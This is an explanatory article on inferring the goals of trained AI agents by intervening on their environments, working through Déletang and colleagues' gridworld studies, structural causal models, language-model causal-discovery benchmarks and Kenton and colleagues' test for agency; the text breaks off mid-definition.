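# Finding out what an AI agent is after by changing its environment

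## What is an environment-level intervention, and why is watching an agent not enough?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes and acts on its surroundings, which are called its *environment*. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent's moves, and a warehouse robot's is the warehouse floor. For a language model with access to a company's files and email, the environment is those files and the people who write the messages. An agent's *goal* is the outcome it steers towards, which may differ from the outcome its designers wanted. For example, if engineers reward a robot for fetching parcels, it can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the parcels during training.

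Engineers train most modern agents instead of programming them line by line, so no line of code states the goal. Training produces a large set of numbers, the agent's weights, and nobody can simply read a goal off them. Researchers can instead use an *environment-level intervention*, a controlled change to the agent's surroundings, such as moving an object, changing a rule or rewording an instruction. They leave the agent's weights and internal states alone and record how its behaviour responds. A *latent edit*, by contrast, overwrites part of what the agent has stored or computed internally. The theory for interpreting both comes from causal inference, the study of what follows when someone intervenes in a system.

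Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues that evaluators should study the agent in its environment, rather than the model by itself, and should look beyond performance outcomes. An agent can score well while pursuing any goal that happens to produce success on the test. A low score is ambiguous too, because an agent that consistently fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

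### The loop between agent and environment

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from DeepMind, write the exchange between agent and environment as four equations. At each time step t there is a state of the world w, an observation o, a state of the agent's memory m, and an action a:

- wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω): the new state of the world follows from its last state and the agent's last action.
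- oₜ = O(wₜ, ω): the observation follows from the state of the world, and usually carries only part of it.
- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω): the new memory follows from the last memory and the new observation.
- aₜ = A(mₜ, ω): the action follows from the memory.

The symbol ω stands for chance, which in practice is a simulator's random seed. Fixing the seed determines everything else, so a researcher can replay an episode exactly, or rewind it to a chosen step, change one thing and continue from there.

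W and O describe the environment, and M and A describe the agent. The memory mₜ is the agent's *latent state*. In a neural network, it consists of activations, the numbers the network computes from its input as it runs. M and A make up the *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. Some agents also have a *world model*, an internal approximation of W that represents how the world responds to their actions. Engineers build one into some agents for planning. In other agents, any world model is implicit, and researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, credits human planning to a mental model of this sort, which people can alter at will to imagine other circumstances.

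None of the four equations contains a goal. A goal is a hypothesis about why M and A have the form they do, and it is useful because it lets us predict actions in untested circumstances.

In the equations, an environment-level intervention sets wₜ or oₜ, or replaces the function W when the experimenter changes a rule of the world. The agent's memory will usually change as a result, but only through M, which runs as normal. A latent edit sets mₜ directly and bypasses M for that step.

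Suppose a cleaning robot is returning to its charger in the kitchen. An experimenter could move the charger into the hall, which changes w. They could feed the robot's camera a doctored picture of a charger in the hall, which changes o. Or they could write into its memory the pattern of activations that normally accompanies the sight of a charger in the hall, which changes m. The robot might turn towards the hall in all three cases, but it will find a charger there only in the first. Only the latent edit requires the experimenter to work out which activations represent the charger's position. A careless edit can put the memory into a state that no sequence of observations would produce.

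Forcing an action, for example by pushing the robot sideways, is an environment-level intervention because it does not change the agent's memory and affects the agent only through the next state of the world. The scheme also covers language models, as Déletang and colleagues noted of GPT-3. The observation is the text the model is given, including instructions, and the action is the text it produces.

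### Causes written as equations

The four equations are an example of a *structural causal model*. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define such a model by a set of background variables U that the model does not explain, a set of variables V that it does explain, a function for each variable in V that computes its value from its causes, and a probability distribution over U. All the randomness comes from U. Structural models are one of several frameworks for causal inference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. In a structural model, the equations make these assumptions explicit.

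The equations are causal because of how they handle interference. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone then forces the flame to 1 by other means, we model this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaving every other equation as it was. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3. Someone who saw a low flame on an undisturbed grill could conclude that the knob was low, but forcing the flame low gives no information about the knob.

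The *do-operator* puts this difference into notation. P(Y | X=x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the probability of Y after someone replaces X's equation with the constant x.

The two can point in opposite directions when X and Y share a common cause, called a *confounder*. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic where the confounder is age. With one number filled in, their equations describe doctors who give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The youngest 40% of patients would recover under treatment 0, but only the youngest 20% would under treatment 1, so treatment 0 is twice as good. In the clinic's records, a quarter of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, because the doctors reserve treatment 0 for patients too old to recover on either, so someone relying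 on the records would pick the worse treatment.

Sometimes an analyst can repair this without an experiment. If Z is a measured variable that accounts for all the confounding, Pearl gives the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z=z) P(Z=z),

which compares cases with the same z and then averages over how common each z is. It needs cases of every kind, though. In the clinic no young patient ever receives treatment 0, so the records are silent on how young patients would fare with it. Trained agents often leave an observer in the same position.

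### Two robots with identical records

Consider an invented warehouse with an east bay and a west bay. On each shift a dispatcher picks one of them, with equal probability, then has a parcel put there and switches on the lamp above it. A robot enters one of the bays. The *parcel robot* heads for the parcel and the *lamp robot* heads for the lit lamp. Either one ends up in the wrong bay on 2% of shifts because its wheels slip. As structural equations:

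- choice = east or west, by a fair coin
- parcel = choice
- lamp = choice
- bay entered = parcel (for the parcel robot) or lamp (for the lamp robot), reversed if the wheels slip

The dispatcher's choice is a confounder because it makes the parcel and the lamp robot's movements vary together, although neither affects the other. Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. *Association* concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. *Intervention* concerns what would happen if someone set a variable. A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Here are the answers for the two robots.

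| Kind of query | Probability that the robot enters the east bay | Parcel robot | Lamp robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | when the parcel is seen in the east | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Association | when the lamp is seen lit in the east | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Intervention | do(parcel = east) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | do(lamp = east) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Counterfactual | had the parcel been west, on a shift when parcel, lamp and robot were all east | 0 | 1 |

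The association rows are the same because the parcel and the lamp are always on the same side, and observing a million more shifts would not change that. We get the third row by replacing the parcel's equation with "parcel = east" and keeping the other equations. The lamp still follows the dispatcher and is in the east half the time. The parcel's position doesn't affect the lamp robot, so the robot enters the east bay with probability 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.50.

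Real dispatchers, however, make mistakes. Suppose this one lights the wrong lamp on one shift in twenty. Over 1,000 shifts, the parcel and the lit lamp would be in different places about 50 times. On those shifts, the parcel robot would go to the parcel about 49 times and the lamp robot about once. An observer could then tell the robots apart, provided they had recorded which lamp was lit and nothing else about those shifts was unusual. An observer who never thought of the lamp would see one robot reach the parcel 98% of the time and the other 93%, and would probably suspect that the second had a mechanical fault.

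Pearl's statement that no amount of passively collected data yields interventional answers is therefore about data alone, and data combined with the right assumptions can be enough. An experiment needs fewer assumptions. Placing the parcel by coin toss shows that the lamp robot isn't following the parcel, even if the experimenter has never noticed the lamp. Finding out what the robot follows instead takes a further guess and a further experiment.

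The change also has to be an intervention in the technical sense, which means it sets one variable and leaves the mechanisms that determine the others unchanged. If the worker who carries the parcel across also switches the lamps, both robots will follow the parcel and we won't be able to tell them apart.

Computing the counterfactual row takes one more step. On that shift the robot entered the bay it was heading for, so we know its wheels did not slip. We hold that fact fixed, put the parcel in the west, leave the lamp in the east, and solve the equations again. The parcel robot would certainly have gone west. The experiment do(parcel = west) gives only a 98% chance of this, because the wheels may slip on a new shift.

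Two agents can behave the same way in every such experiment and still differ in their counterfactuals. Suppose one robot tosses a coin to pick a bay, and another tosses a coin to choose between the parcel's bay and the opposite one. Each robot enters the east bay half the time, wherever the experimenter puts the parcel. But if only the parcel had moved and the coin had landed the same way, the second robot would have switched bays and the first would not. Pearl argues that controlled experiments cannot settle such questions because nobody can rerun patients who received a drug without it. A researcher can rerun a simulated agent with one thing changed by restoring the starting state and the random seed. When an agent works in the real world, or its owner restricts access to the simulator, Déletang and colleagues rely on prior knowledge of similar agents, and they concede that nobody can then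 check the answer empirically.

### From sealed boxes to causal diagrams

The idea of studying a system's purpose from outside is older than AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) separated the study of an object's outputs and their relation to its inputs from the study of its internal organisation. They called behaviour purposeful if it could be interpreted as directed to a goal, and conceded that this wording was vague. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft.

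The essay's account of feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour as it unfolds, was more useful to an experimenter. If an experimenter moves the target of such a system, the system should change its path. But an experimenter who intervenes too late can miss a goal that is there. In the essay's example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the strike once it has begun, so moving the frog mid-strike would not change the snake's path, even though the snake had aimed at the frog.

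Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) made studying a system from the outside into a general method, which he called the problem of the Black Box. An engineer has a sealed device, such as a faulty secret bomb-sight, and must work out what they can by acting on its inputs and recording its outputs. The engineer can learn only what can be derived from that record. Ashby gave the example of a spring-driven wheel turning in liquid and an electrical circuit. If both are suitably adjusted and their insides are covered, no sequence of tests can tell them apart. Environment-level interventions have the same limit. They can establish how an agent responds to its surroundings, but many different internal mechanisms could produce the same responses.

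Cybernetics had the experiments but no formal account of how manipulation relates to statistical evidence. That account was assembled from work in other fields. *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Jerzy Neyman contributed the statistics of randomised experiments, and economists, beginning with Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, modelled an intervention as a change to an equation. Pearl put this idea into graphs and algorithms in the 1990s.

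The application to artificial agents is recent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used causal diagrams to work out theoretically which changes in an environment would affect an ideal agent's optimal decision. Déletang and colleagues examined trained agents in six small gridworld studies, in which an analyst changes the world and builds a causal model from the agents' responses. These agents had finished learning before the analyst intervened. Later work adds mechanism interventions, which change a rule of the environment and let the agent adapt its policy.

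## How is a causal model of an agent built by changing its environment?

Déletang and colleagues illustrate their method with six studies in gridworlds, which are maps of square tiles that an agent crosses one tile at a time. The analyst in their method knows nothing about an agent's training and never looks inside its network, but the team had trained or scripted the agents itself and knew the right answers beforehand. The studies therefore show that the method can recover a difference someone already suspects, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

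### From replayed episodes to a model

The simulator saves every step of an episode. If the analyst rewinds to the third step and moves an object, the new episode is identical to the original up to that step, and any later difference results from the move.

Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, the software released with the studies, carries out an intervention by copying a saved step, editing the copy and redrawing the board so that the agent sees the change. Even a simple change can take several edits. For example, moving a reward pill also requires moving the invisible tile beneath it that ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode would still end at the pill's old position.

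An analysis goes through these steps:

1. The analyst places the agent in test environments, makes exploratory changes and sees which questions are worth asking.
2. They choose a few variables that summarise an episode, such as "which end of the maze the agent entered". A variable can also stand for a hypothesis, such as "the agent avoids lava".
3. They write down a structural causal model of these variables.
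4. They run many simulated episodes, called *rollouts*, and estimate the model's probabilities from the counts.
5. They query the model about associations, interventions or counterfactuals, and check the answers against new simulations where they can.

For the fourth step, Déletang and colleagues used a *flat Dirichlet prior*, which treats all possible values of the unknown probabilities as equally likely before any data arrive. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary episode for each possible outcome. With K possible outcomes, one that occurs in n out of N episodes has an estimated probability of (n + 1)/(N + K). An agent that succeeds in all of 250 episodes therefore has an estimated success probability of 251/252, or 0.996. That figure appears many times in the results and probably often means that the agent never failed.

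With no episodes, the same formula gives each of two outcomes a probability of 0.5. Many informative situations never arise on their own, so an analyst who wants to know what happens when lava appears next to an agent has to create that situation and run new episodes from it. Otherwise the model will still return an answer, but one that comes from the prior.

### A maze with two clues

One study closely resembles the case of the parcel robot and the lamp robot. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and has to collect a pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where each type of floor always went with the same pill position. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those agent A trained in, both agents nearly always go to the pill.

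In the causal model, T is the end the agent enters, R is the side the pill is on and F is the type of floor. An unobserved confounder C determines both R and F, and the agent's choice T may depend on either. In undisturbed mazes, the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left is

P(T=l | R=l) = Σ_f P(T=l | F=f, R=l) P(F=f | R=l).

If an experimenter puts the pill on the left whatever the floor, Pearl's formula for measured confounding, known as the *adjustment formula*, gives

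P(T=l | do(R=l)) = Σ_f P(T=l | F=f, R=l) P(F=f).

The agent's behaviour enters both formulas through the same term, and only the weights differ. In an undisturbed maze with the pill on the left, the floor is always the type that goes with the left, so that floor gets all the weight. When the experimenter places the pill, each floor gets a weight of about one half. Averaging over F is enough, even though C is unobserved, because C can affect the agent's choice only through the pill and the floor.

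The second formula requires the agent's behaviour on the mismatched floor, which undisturbed mazes never reveal. Déletang and colleagues therefore picked episodes at random and switched the pill to the other arm before the agent moved. They also randomised the floor in the same way. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 rollouts:

| What the experimenter does | What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
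|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; pill is on the left | goes to the pill | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Nothing; pill is on the right | goes to the pill | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the left | goes to the pill | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the right | goes to the pill | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Sets one type of floor | goes to the side that usually goes with it | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Sets the other type of floor | goes to the side that usually goes with it | 0.987 | 0.497 |

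Agent A goes to the pill almost every time on the matching floor and almost never on the mismatched one, which averages to about one half. If an agent follows only the floor, its two results for a moved pill are the shares of the two floor types in the sample, so they should add up to 1, and Agent A's add up to 1.009.

As with the lamp robot, moving the reward only ruled out one thing agent A might follow, and the floor experiment was needed to identify what guides it. The results still fit two descriptions of its goal. Agent A may want to reach a particular arm, or it may want the pill and use the floor as the best sign of where the pill is.

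### Memory, and pills in unfamiliar places

An agent that needs to remember something can store it internally or use the world as a reminder, as people do when they leave a letter by the front door. The two strategies can produce the same behaviour. In the memory study, an agent sees a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor that indicates which way to turn at the far end. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it soon loses sight of the patch.

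Agent a has a memory layer in its network, and agent b has none. Yet agent b reaches the correct end in about 98% of undisturbed episodes. It walks along the wall on the side where it will have to turn, so its position indicates which way to go.

After three steps, the experimenter pushes the agent to the opposite wall. Agent a still reaches the correct end with probability 0.996, whichever cue it saw. Agent b succeeds with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, whereas it would be right about half the time if it had only lost track. This shows that agent b turns towards whichever wall it is next to. The experimenter therefore learns something about how the agent uses its latent state without reading or editing it.

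Another study tests whether an agent can find a pill anywhere in a square room. Agent A trained with pills all over the room, and agent B trained only with pills in the southern quadrant. Both look competent when the pill is in the south. When the experimenter moves the pill to other quadrants, agent A's success rate stays at or above 0.985 in every quadrant, but agent B's falls from 0.986 in the south to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north.

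Déletang and colleagues treat this as a test of how well a skill generalises, but it also bears on the agent's goals. In the code that Google DeepMind released, agent B starts every episode in the northern quadrant, so it misses most of the pills closest to it. We would expect this if training had taught it to walk to the far corner. But it could also fail this way if it wants the pill and does not recognise it in unfamiliar places. The model has a variable for whether the agent collected the pill, but none for where the agent went. Adding one would help to separate the two explanations.

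### What one episode can tell us about an unknown agent

Sometimes an analyst cannot rerun an episode with a different environment. In the gated-room study, two rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and one of two gates opens at random. An analyst sees an unknown agent go through the open gate and take the red pill, and wants to know which pill it would have taken if the other gate had opened instead.

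Déletang and colleagues answered with the help of a reference population. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, measured how each behaves, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. After the analyst sees it take a red pill, the probability that it is a red-lover is 0.996. A red-lover would take red behind the other gate with probability 0.996, and a green-lover would do so with probability 0.004. The counterfactual probability is therefore

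0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

This near-certainty depends on there being only two types. Suppose we add a third, equally common type that takes red behind the left gate and green behind the right. If the unknown agent took red behind the left gate, it is about as likely to be the third type as a red-lover. The probability that it would also have taken red behind the right gate falls from 0.992 to about one half. Déletang and colleagues accept that there is no meaningful answer without a suitable reference class.

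### Which agent is leading?

The analyst knew the direction of every causal arrow in the studies so far, but not in the leader-imitator study. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing a direction at random, and the other tries to match it.

The blue and red agents move simultaneously, so the timing of their moves doesn't show which one leads. More records don't help either. If blue leads, the probability of a pair of moves is P(B) P(R | B), where B and R are the moves of the blue and red agents. If red leads, it is P(R) P(B | R). These are two ways of writing the same joint distribution, so both hypotheses fit the records equally well.

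The experimenter breaks the tie by forcing red to step left and watching blue. Suppose that either agent is equally likely to be the leader and that the imitator fails to match 10% of the time. If blue is the leader, it ignores red and steps left with probability 0.5. If red is the leader, blue copies it and steps left with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that blue leads:

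- If blue steps left: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.357.
- If blue steps right: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.833.

The calculation omits the likelihood of red's own move because the experimenter chose that move. Déletang and colleagues published values of 0.361 and 0.823, which they estimated from 1,000 rollouts.

However, their published figures do not quite fit their description of the imitator. They write that it takes a random action 10% of the time, and the released code does the same. A random action matches the leader's half the time, so this imitator would fail to match in only 5% of episodes, and the two results would be 0.345 and 0.909. The published figures look like those of an imitator that fails to match about 10% of the time, but the conclusion is the same either way.

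A single push is weak evidence, but the experimenter can repeat it. With a 10% mismatch rate, each match multiplies the odds that red leads by 1.8, and each mismatch divides them by 5. After nine matches and one mismatch, the odds are about 40 to 1 that red is the leader.

In the model for this study, the arrow between the two agents points in opposite directions under the two hypotheses, which a single ordinary causal graph cannot represent. *Probability trees*, branching diagrams of how events can unfold, can represent causal dependencies that hold only in some branches. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) sets out algorithms for answering association, intervention and counterfactual queries on such trees. But the trees do not explicitly represent independence between variables, so a causal graph is more compact when either would work.

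### A key that matters only when the door is closed

The last study is designed to measure an effect that passes through the agent's own decision. A pill lies behind a door, which may be open or closed, and a key is in the room. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors. Agent B trained only with closed doors and always fetches the key. The analyst wants to know whether the state of the door (D) affects the reward (R) by changing whether the agent takes the key (K).

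| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when the agent happens to take the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Success rate when it happens to leave the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Success rate when the experimenter supplies the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Success rate when the experimenter removes the key | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Probability of taking the key after the experimenter closes the door | 0.998 | 0.998 |
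| Probability of taking the key after the experimenter opens the door | 0.513 | 0.996 |

When the experimenter decides whether the agent gets a key, by removing it from the room or putting it straight into the agent's inventory, the success rate is 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it. In agent A's undisturbed episodes, the key looks useless because the agent succeeds slightly more often without it. The door confounds that comparison, since agent A almost never leaves the key behind when the door is closed. Agent B's 0.445 is unreliable because agent B hardly ever leaves the key behind, so the estimate comes from very few episodes and the prior.

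The bottom two rows show that the door influences agent A's decision about the key but not agent B's. Déletang and colleagues say that agent A appears to take the key only if the door is closed, but it still takes the key about half the time when the door is open. Some of these pickups are accidental, since an agent picks up the key by walking over it. But in the released code the room is three tiles by three, and a shortest path to the door could cross the key in at most 37.5% of starting layouts. Agent A therefore seems to sometimes go out of its way for a key it does not need.

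To measure the whole pathway from door to key to reward, Déletang and colleagues chained the two effects together:

f(D=d) = Σ_k P(R=1 | do(K=k)) P(K=k | do(D=d)).

For agent A, this gives

- closed door: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- open door: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B. Déletang and colleagues conclude that agent A uses the pathway from door to key to reward, whereas agent B uses only the link from key to reward.

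That conclusion is sound, but agent A's actual success rate when the door is open is 0.995, not 0.744. The formula gives too low a figure because it applies 0.497, an average over open and closed doors, to episodes with an open door. Without a key, agent A nearly always succeeds if the door is open and cannot succeed if it is closed, so the correct value for open-door episodes is close to 1.

Chaining average effects gives the right success rate only if the key makes the same difference whether the door is open or closed. The 0.234 is an average of two very different effects. The decision about the key makes almost no difference to the reward when the door is open. When the door is closed, an agent that took the key only as often as agent A does with an open door, about half the time, would see its success rate drop by about 0.47. An experimenter could measure this effect directly by keeping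 the door closed and showing the agent a doctored picture of an open one.

Agent B's results hint at its goal. If half of the doors were open in the episodes without a key, a success rate of 0.334 means that agent B reached the pill in only about two-thirds of the episodes with an open door, even though it did not need a key in them. It may have come to pursue the key for its own sake, or its learned routine may have broken down when the key was missing. An experiment with an open door and a key far from the direct route could help separate these explanations by showing how much delay agent B accepts to get the key.

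### What the analyst has to supply

Déletang and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding the right hypotheses and experiments. The floor is easy to spot in the grass-and-sand maze, but they do not expect confounders to be visible in general. The work also takes a lot of human effort, but the explanations use concepts that people understand, because people proposed them.

The studies do not quantify uncertainty either. Déletang and colleagues give the number of rollouts and recommend that future work add confidence intervals. The omission hardly matters for the large effects in these studies. Google DeepMind's public notebook uses only 100 rollouts per condition and plain frequencies, which is enough to distinguish 0.996 from 0.536 but not 0.536 from 0.5.

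It matters much more for rare behaviour. An agent that does something harmful once in 500 episodes on average has a 61% chance of doing nothing harmful in 250 episodes, and would then get the same 0.996 as an agent that never does it. Confidence intervals would expose this problem but would not reveal a missing variable, because they are calculated on the assumption that the analyst's model is correct.

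### Can a machine choose the experiments?

In 2021 Déletang and colleagues did not know how to scale the process up, for example by automating it. Other researchers have automated parts of causal experimentation, though mostly to study environments and artificial systems. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, designed a reward that encourages an agent to intervene in ways that expose errors in a causal model of its environment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that an agent can learn from passive data how to collect its own interventional data.

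Language models can now attempt the whole cycle of choosing an experiment, reading the result and choosing the next. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 6,727 episodes. In each episode, the language model must work out which variables in a hidden structural causal model directly affect an outcome, and by how much. It has a limited budget for observing cases or setting variables. The variables have random names, so the language model cannot guess the answer from general knowledge.

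The main challenge is to separate direct causes from indirect ones. If X affects Z and Z affects the outcome, changing X will change the outcome, so an experimenter can mistake X for a direct cause. To avoid this, the experimenter changes X while holding every other variable fixed. The same problem arises in the key-and-door study, where the door affects the reward both directly and through the agent's decision about the key.

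Liu and colleagues found that a mid-tier model identified the correct structure in 14 of 15 cases when given data from properly controlled experiments, but in 9 when given the same amount of data from experiments that left other variables free. The models rarely produced good data on their own. Of the errors that the team could attribute, 94.4% in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones occurred before the model set up any comparison that could isolate the effect.

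Some of these errors, which Liu and colleagues call errors of experimental design, look more like errors of analysis. In 80% of the linear episodes with stored observational data, the models already had enough data to identify the direct causes but failed to construct the estimate.

Raising the budget 125-fold increased success rates from 17% to 78% in linear systems and from 10% to 73% in nonlinear ones. In the linear systems, most of the gain came from testing more candidates rather than running better experiments. Even with the largest budget, the models ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of linear episodes, compared with 53% of nonlinear ones. Basic statistical tools also improved results considerably. A written five-step procedure led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but they still scored below stronger models.

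These results carry over only partly to the study of agents. The benchmark gives the model a complete list of variables, none of them hidden, so it leaves out the step that Déletang and colleagues found hardest. CausalGame, another 2026 benchmark that Liu and colleagues cite, does include hidden confounding. A simulated agent is in one respect easier to study than the benchmark's systems, because a simulator can replay the same episode with one thing changed, whereas the benchmark compares two randomly chosen groups of cases.

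The evidence favours having a fixed program run the controlled comparisons and having people or language models propose the variables. Five variables with two values each have 32 combinations. At 250 rollouts per combination, the program would need 8,000 rollouts, which is feasible in a gridworld. Twenty such variables have more than a million combinations, so someone would have to decide which of them to test.

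## How can experiments find out whether a system is an agent and what it is after?

Déletang and colleagues knew that the systems in their gridworlds were agents because they had built them. They also left open whether an agent that always fetches a key wants the key itself or only what lies behind the door. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that, under certain assumptions, reveal both whether a system is an agent and which outcomes it pursues for their own sake.

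Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems moved by reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

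Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history we include. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues don't count most trained networks with fixed weights as agents, but they do count the training process.

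Systems also differ in how quickly and effectively they adapt. A person who notices the cold can put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest measuring both the speed and the effectiveness of adaptation.

### Why not judge from behaviour alone?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed a test that needs only a record of behaviour. They compared two explanations of a path through a gridworld with four coloured balloons. A *device* reacts to what is in front of it according to a fixed table, which also takes its last move into account. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons. Both explanations allow for errors, and each gives the recorded moves a certain probability. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

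P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)).

A path straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more probable if the system was an agent than if it was a device. Running in circles for 25 steps was hundreds of millions of times more probable if it was a device. One system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but still counted as an agent because that balloon was so hard to reach.

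This approach selects whichever explanation describes the behaviour more compactly. Kenton and colleagues object that it can't handle very simple choices. If a system only ever chooses between left and right, mentioning a goal can't make the description any shorter than "it goes right". They add that a record contains only what the system did, so a system that is optimal by accident, like the rock, might pass as an agent. Their own test avoids both problems, but someone has to be able to change the world and let the system respond. The test by Orseau and colleagues also works on recordings of systems that nobody can experiment on.

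### Adding the rules to the causal graph

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides to the opposite square. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

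A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have the same graph. To tell the two apart, we need a *mechanised causal graph*, which has an extra node for each variable's *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the floor, the mechanism of U is the placement of the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The idea comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which uses such graphs to show how players' strategies depend on the rules of a game. In that work the modeller labels the decision variables in advance, but Kenton and colleagues leave the labels out because they want to discover which variables are decisions.

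Researchers who model causes often assume that mechanisms are independent. Some countries are more mountainous than others, for example, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way everywhere. Agents break this assumption because their policies depend on how the rest of the world works. The real mouse's graph has arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D, which the clockwork mouse's graph lacks.

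An arrow from the consequences of a choice back to the choice can represent learning, though it may look like backwards causation. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The rule for rewards affects the reward in round one, and that reward affects the policy in round two. If we merge the rounds into a single graph, we get an arrow from the reward rule to the policy.

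Repetition also separates the two kinds of intervention:

- In a *mechanism intervention*, the experimenter changes a rule in every episode, so that the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. The experimenter then measures its policy by watching many episodes after it has stopped learning.
- In an *object-level intervention*, the experimenter changes a variable in one episode after the mouse has settled on a policy. The mouse has no chance to adapt its policy to the change.

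Moving the pill in the grass-and-sand maze was an object-level intervention. The test for agency relies on mechanism interventions.

### What the mouse does when the rules change

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. Here are the results for some other settings:

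| Chance of not slipping (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Its sign flips when either p or q crosses one half, and flips back if the other crosses too. A mouse that wants cheese and has time to learn will therefore switch sides if the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left or makes the floor so icy that the mouse usually slips, while the clockwork mouse will keep turning right.

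The last row shows how an experimenter could miss an agent. Making the floor somewhat icier, so that p falls from 0.75 to 0.60, doesn't change the best choice, so a mouse that responds perfectly would behave just like the clockwork one. The experimenter has to find a change large enough to make a different policy better.

### Separating means from ends

The mouse responds both to the ice and to the placement of the cheese. It might want only the cheese, or it might also care about its position. To find out, the experimenter cuts the link from position to cheese by letting a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets cheese, and gives the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that wants only the cheese then has no reason to adapt to the ice, while one that also likes the right-hand square for its own sake would still adapt.

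Kenton and colleagues call this kind of cut a *structural mechanism intervention*. It changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its direct causes in the graph. They use such cuts to define a *terminal edge*, which is an arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, that meets two conditions:

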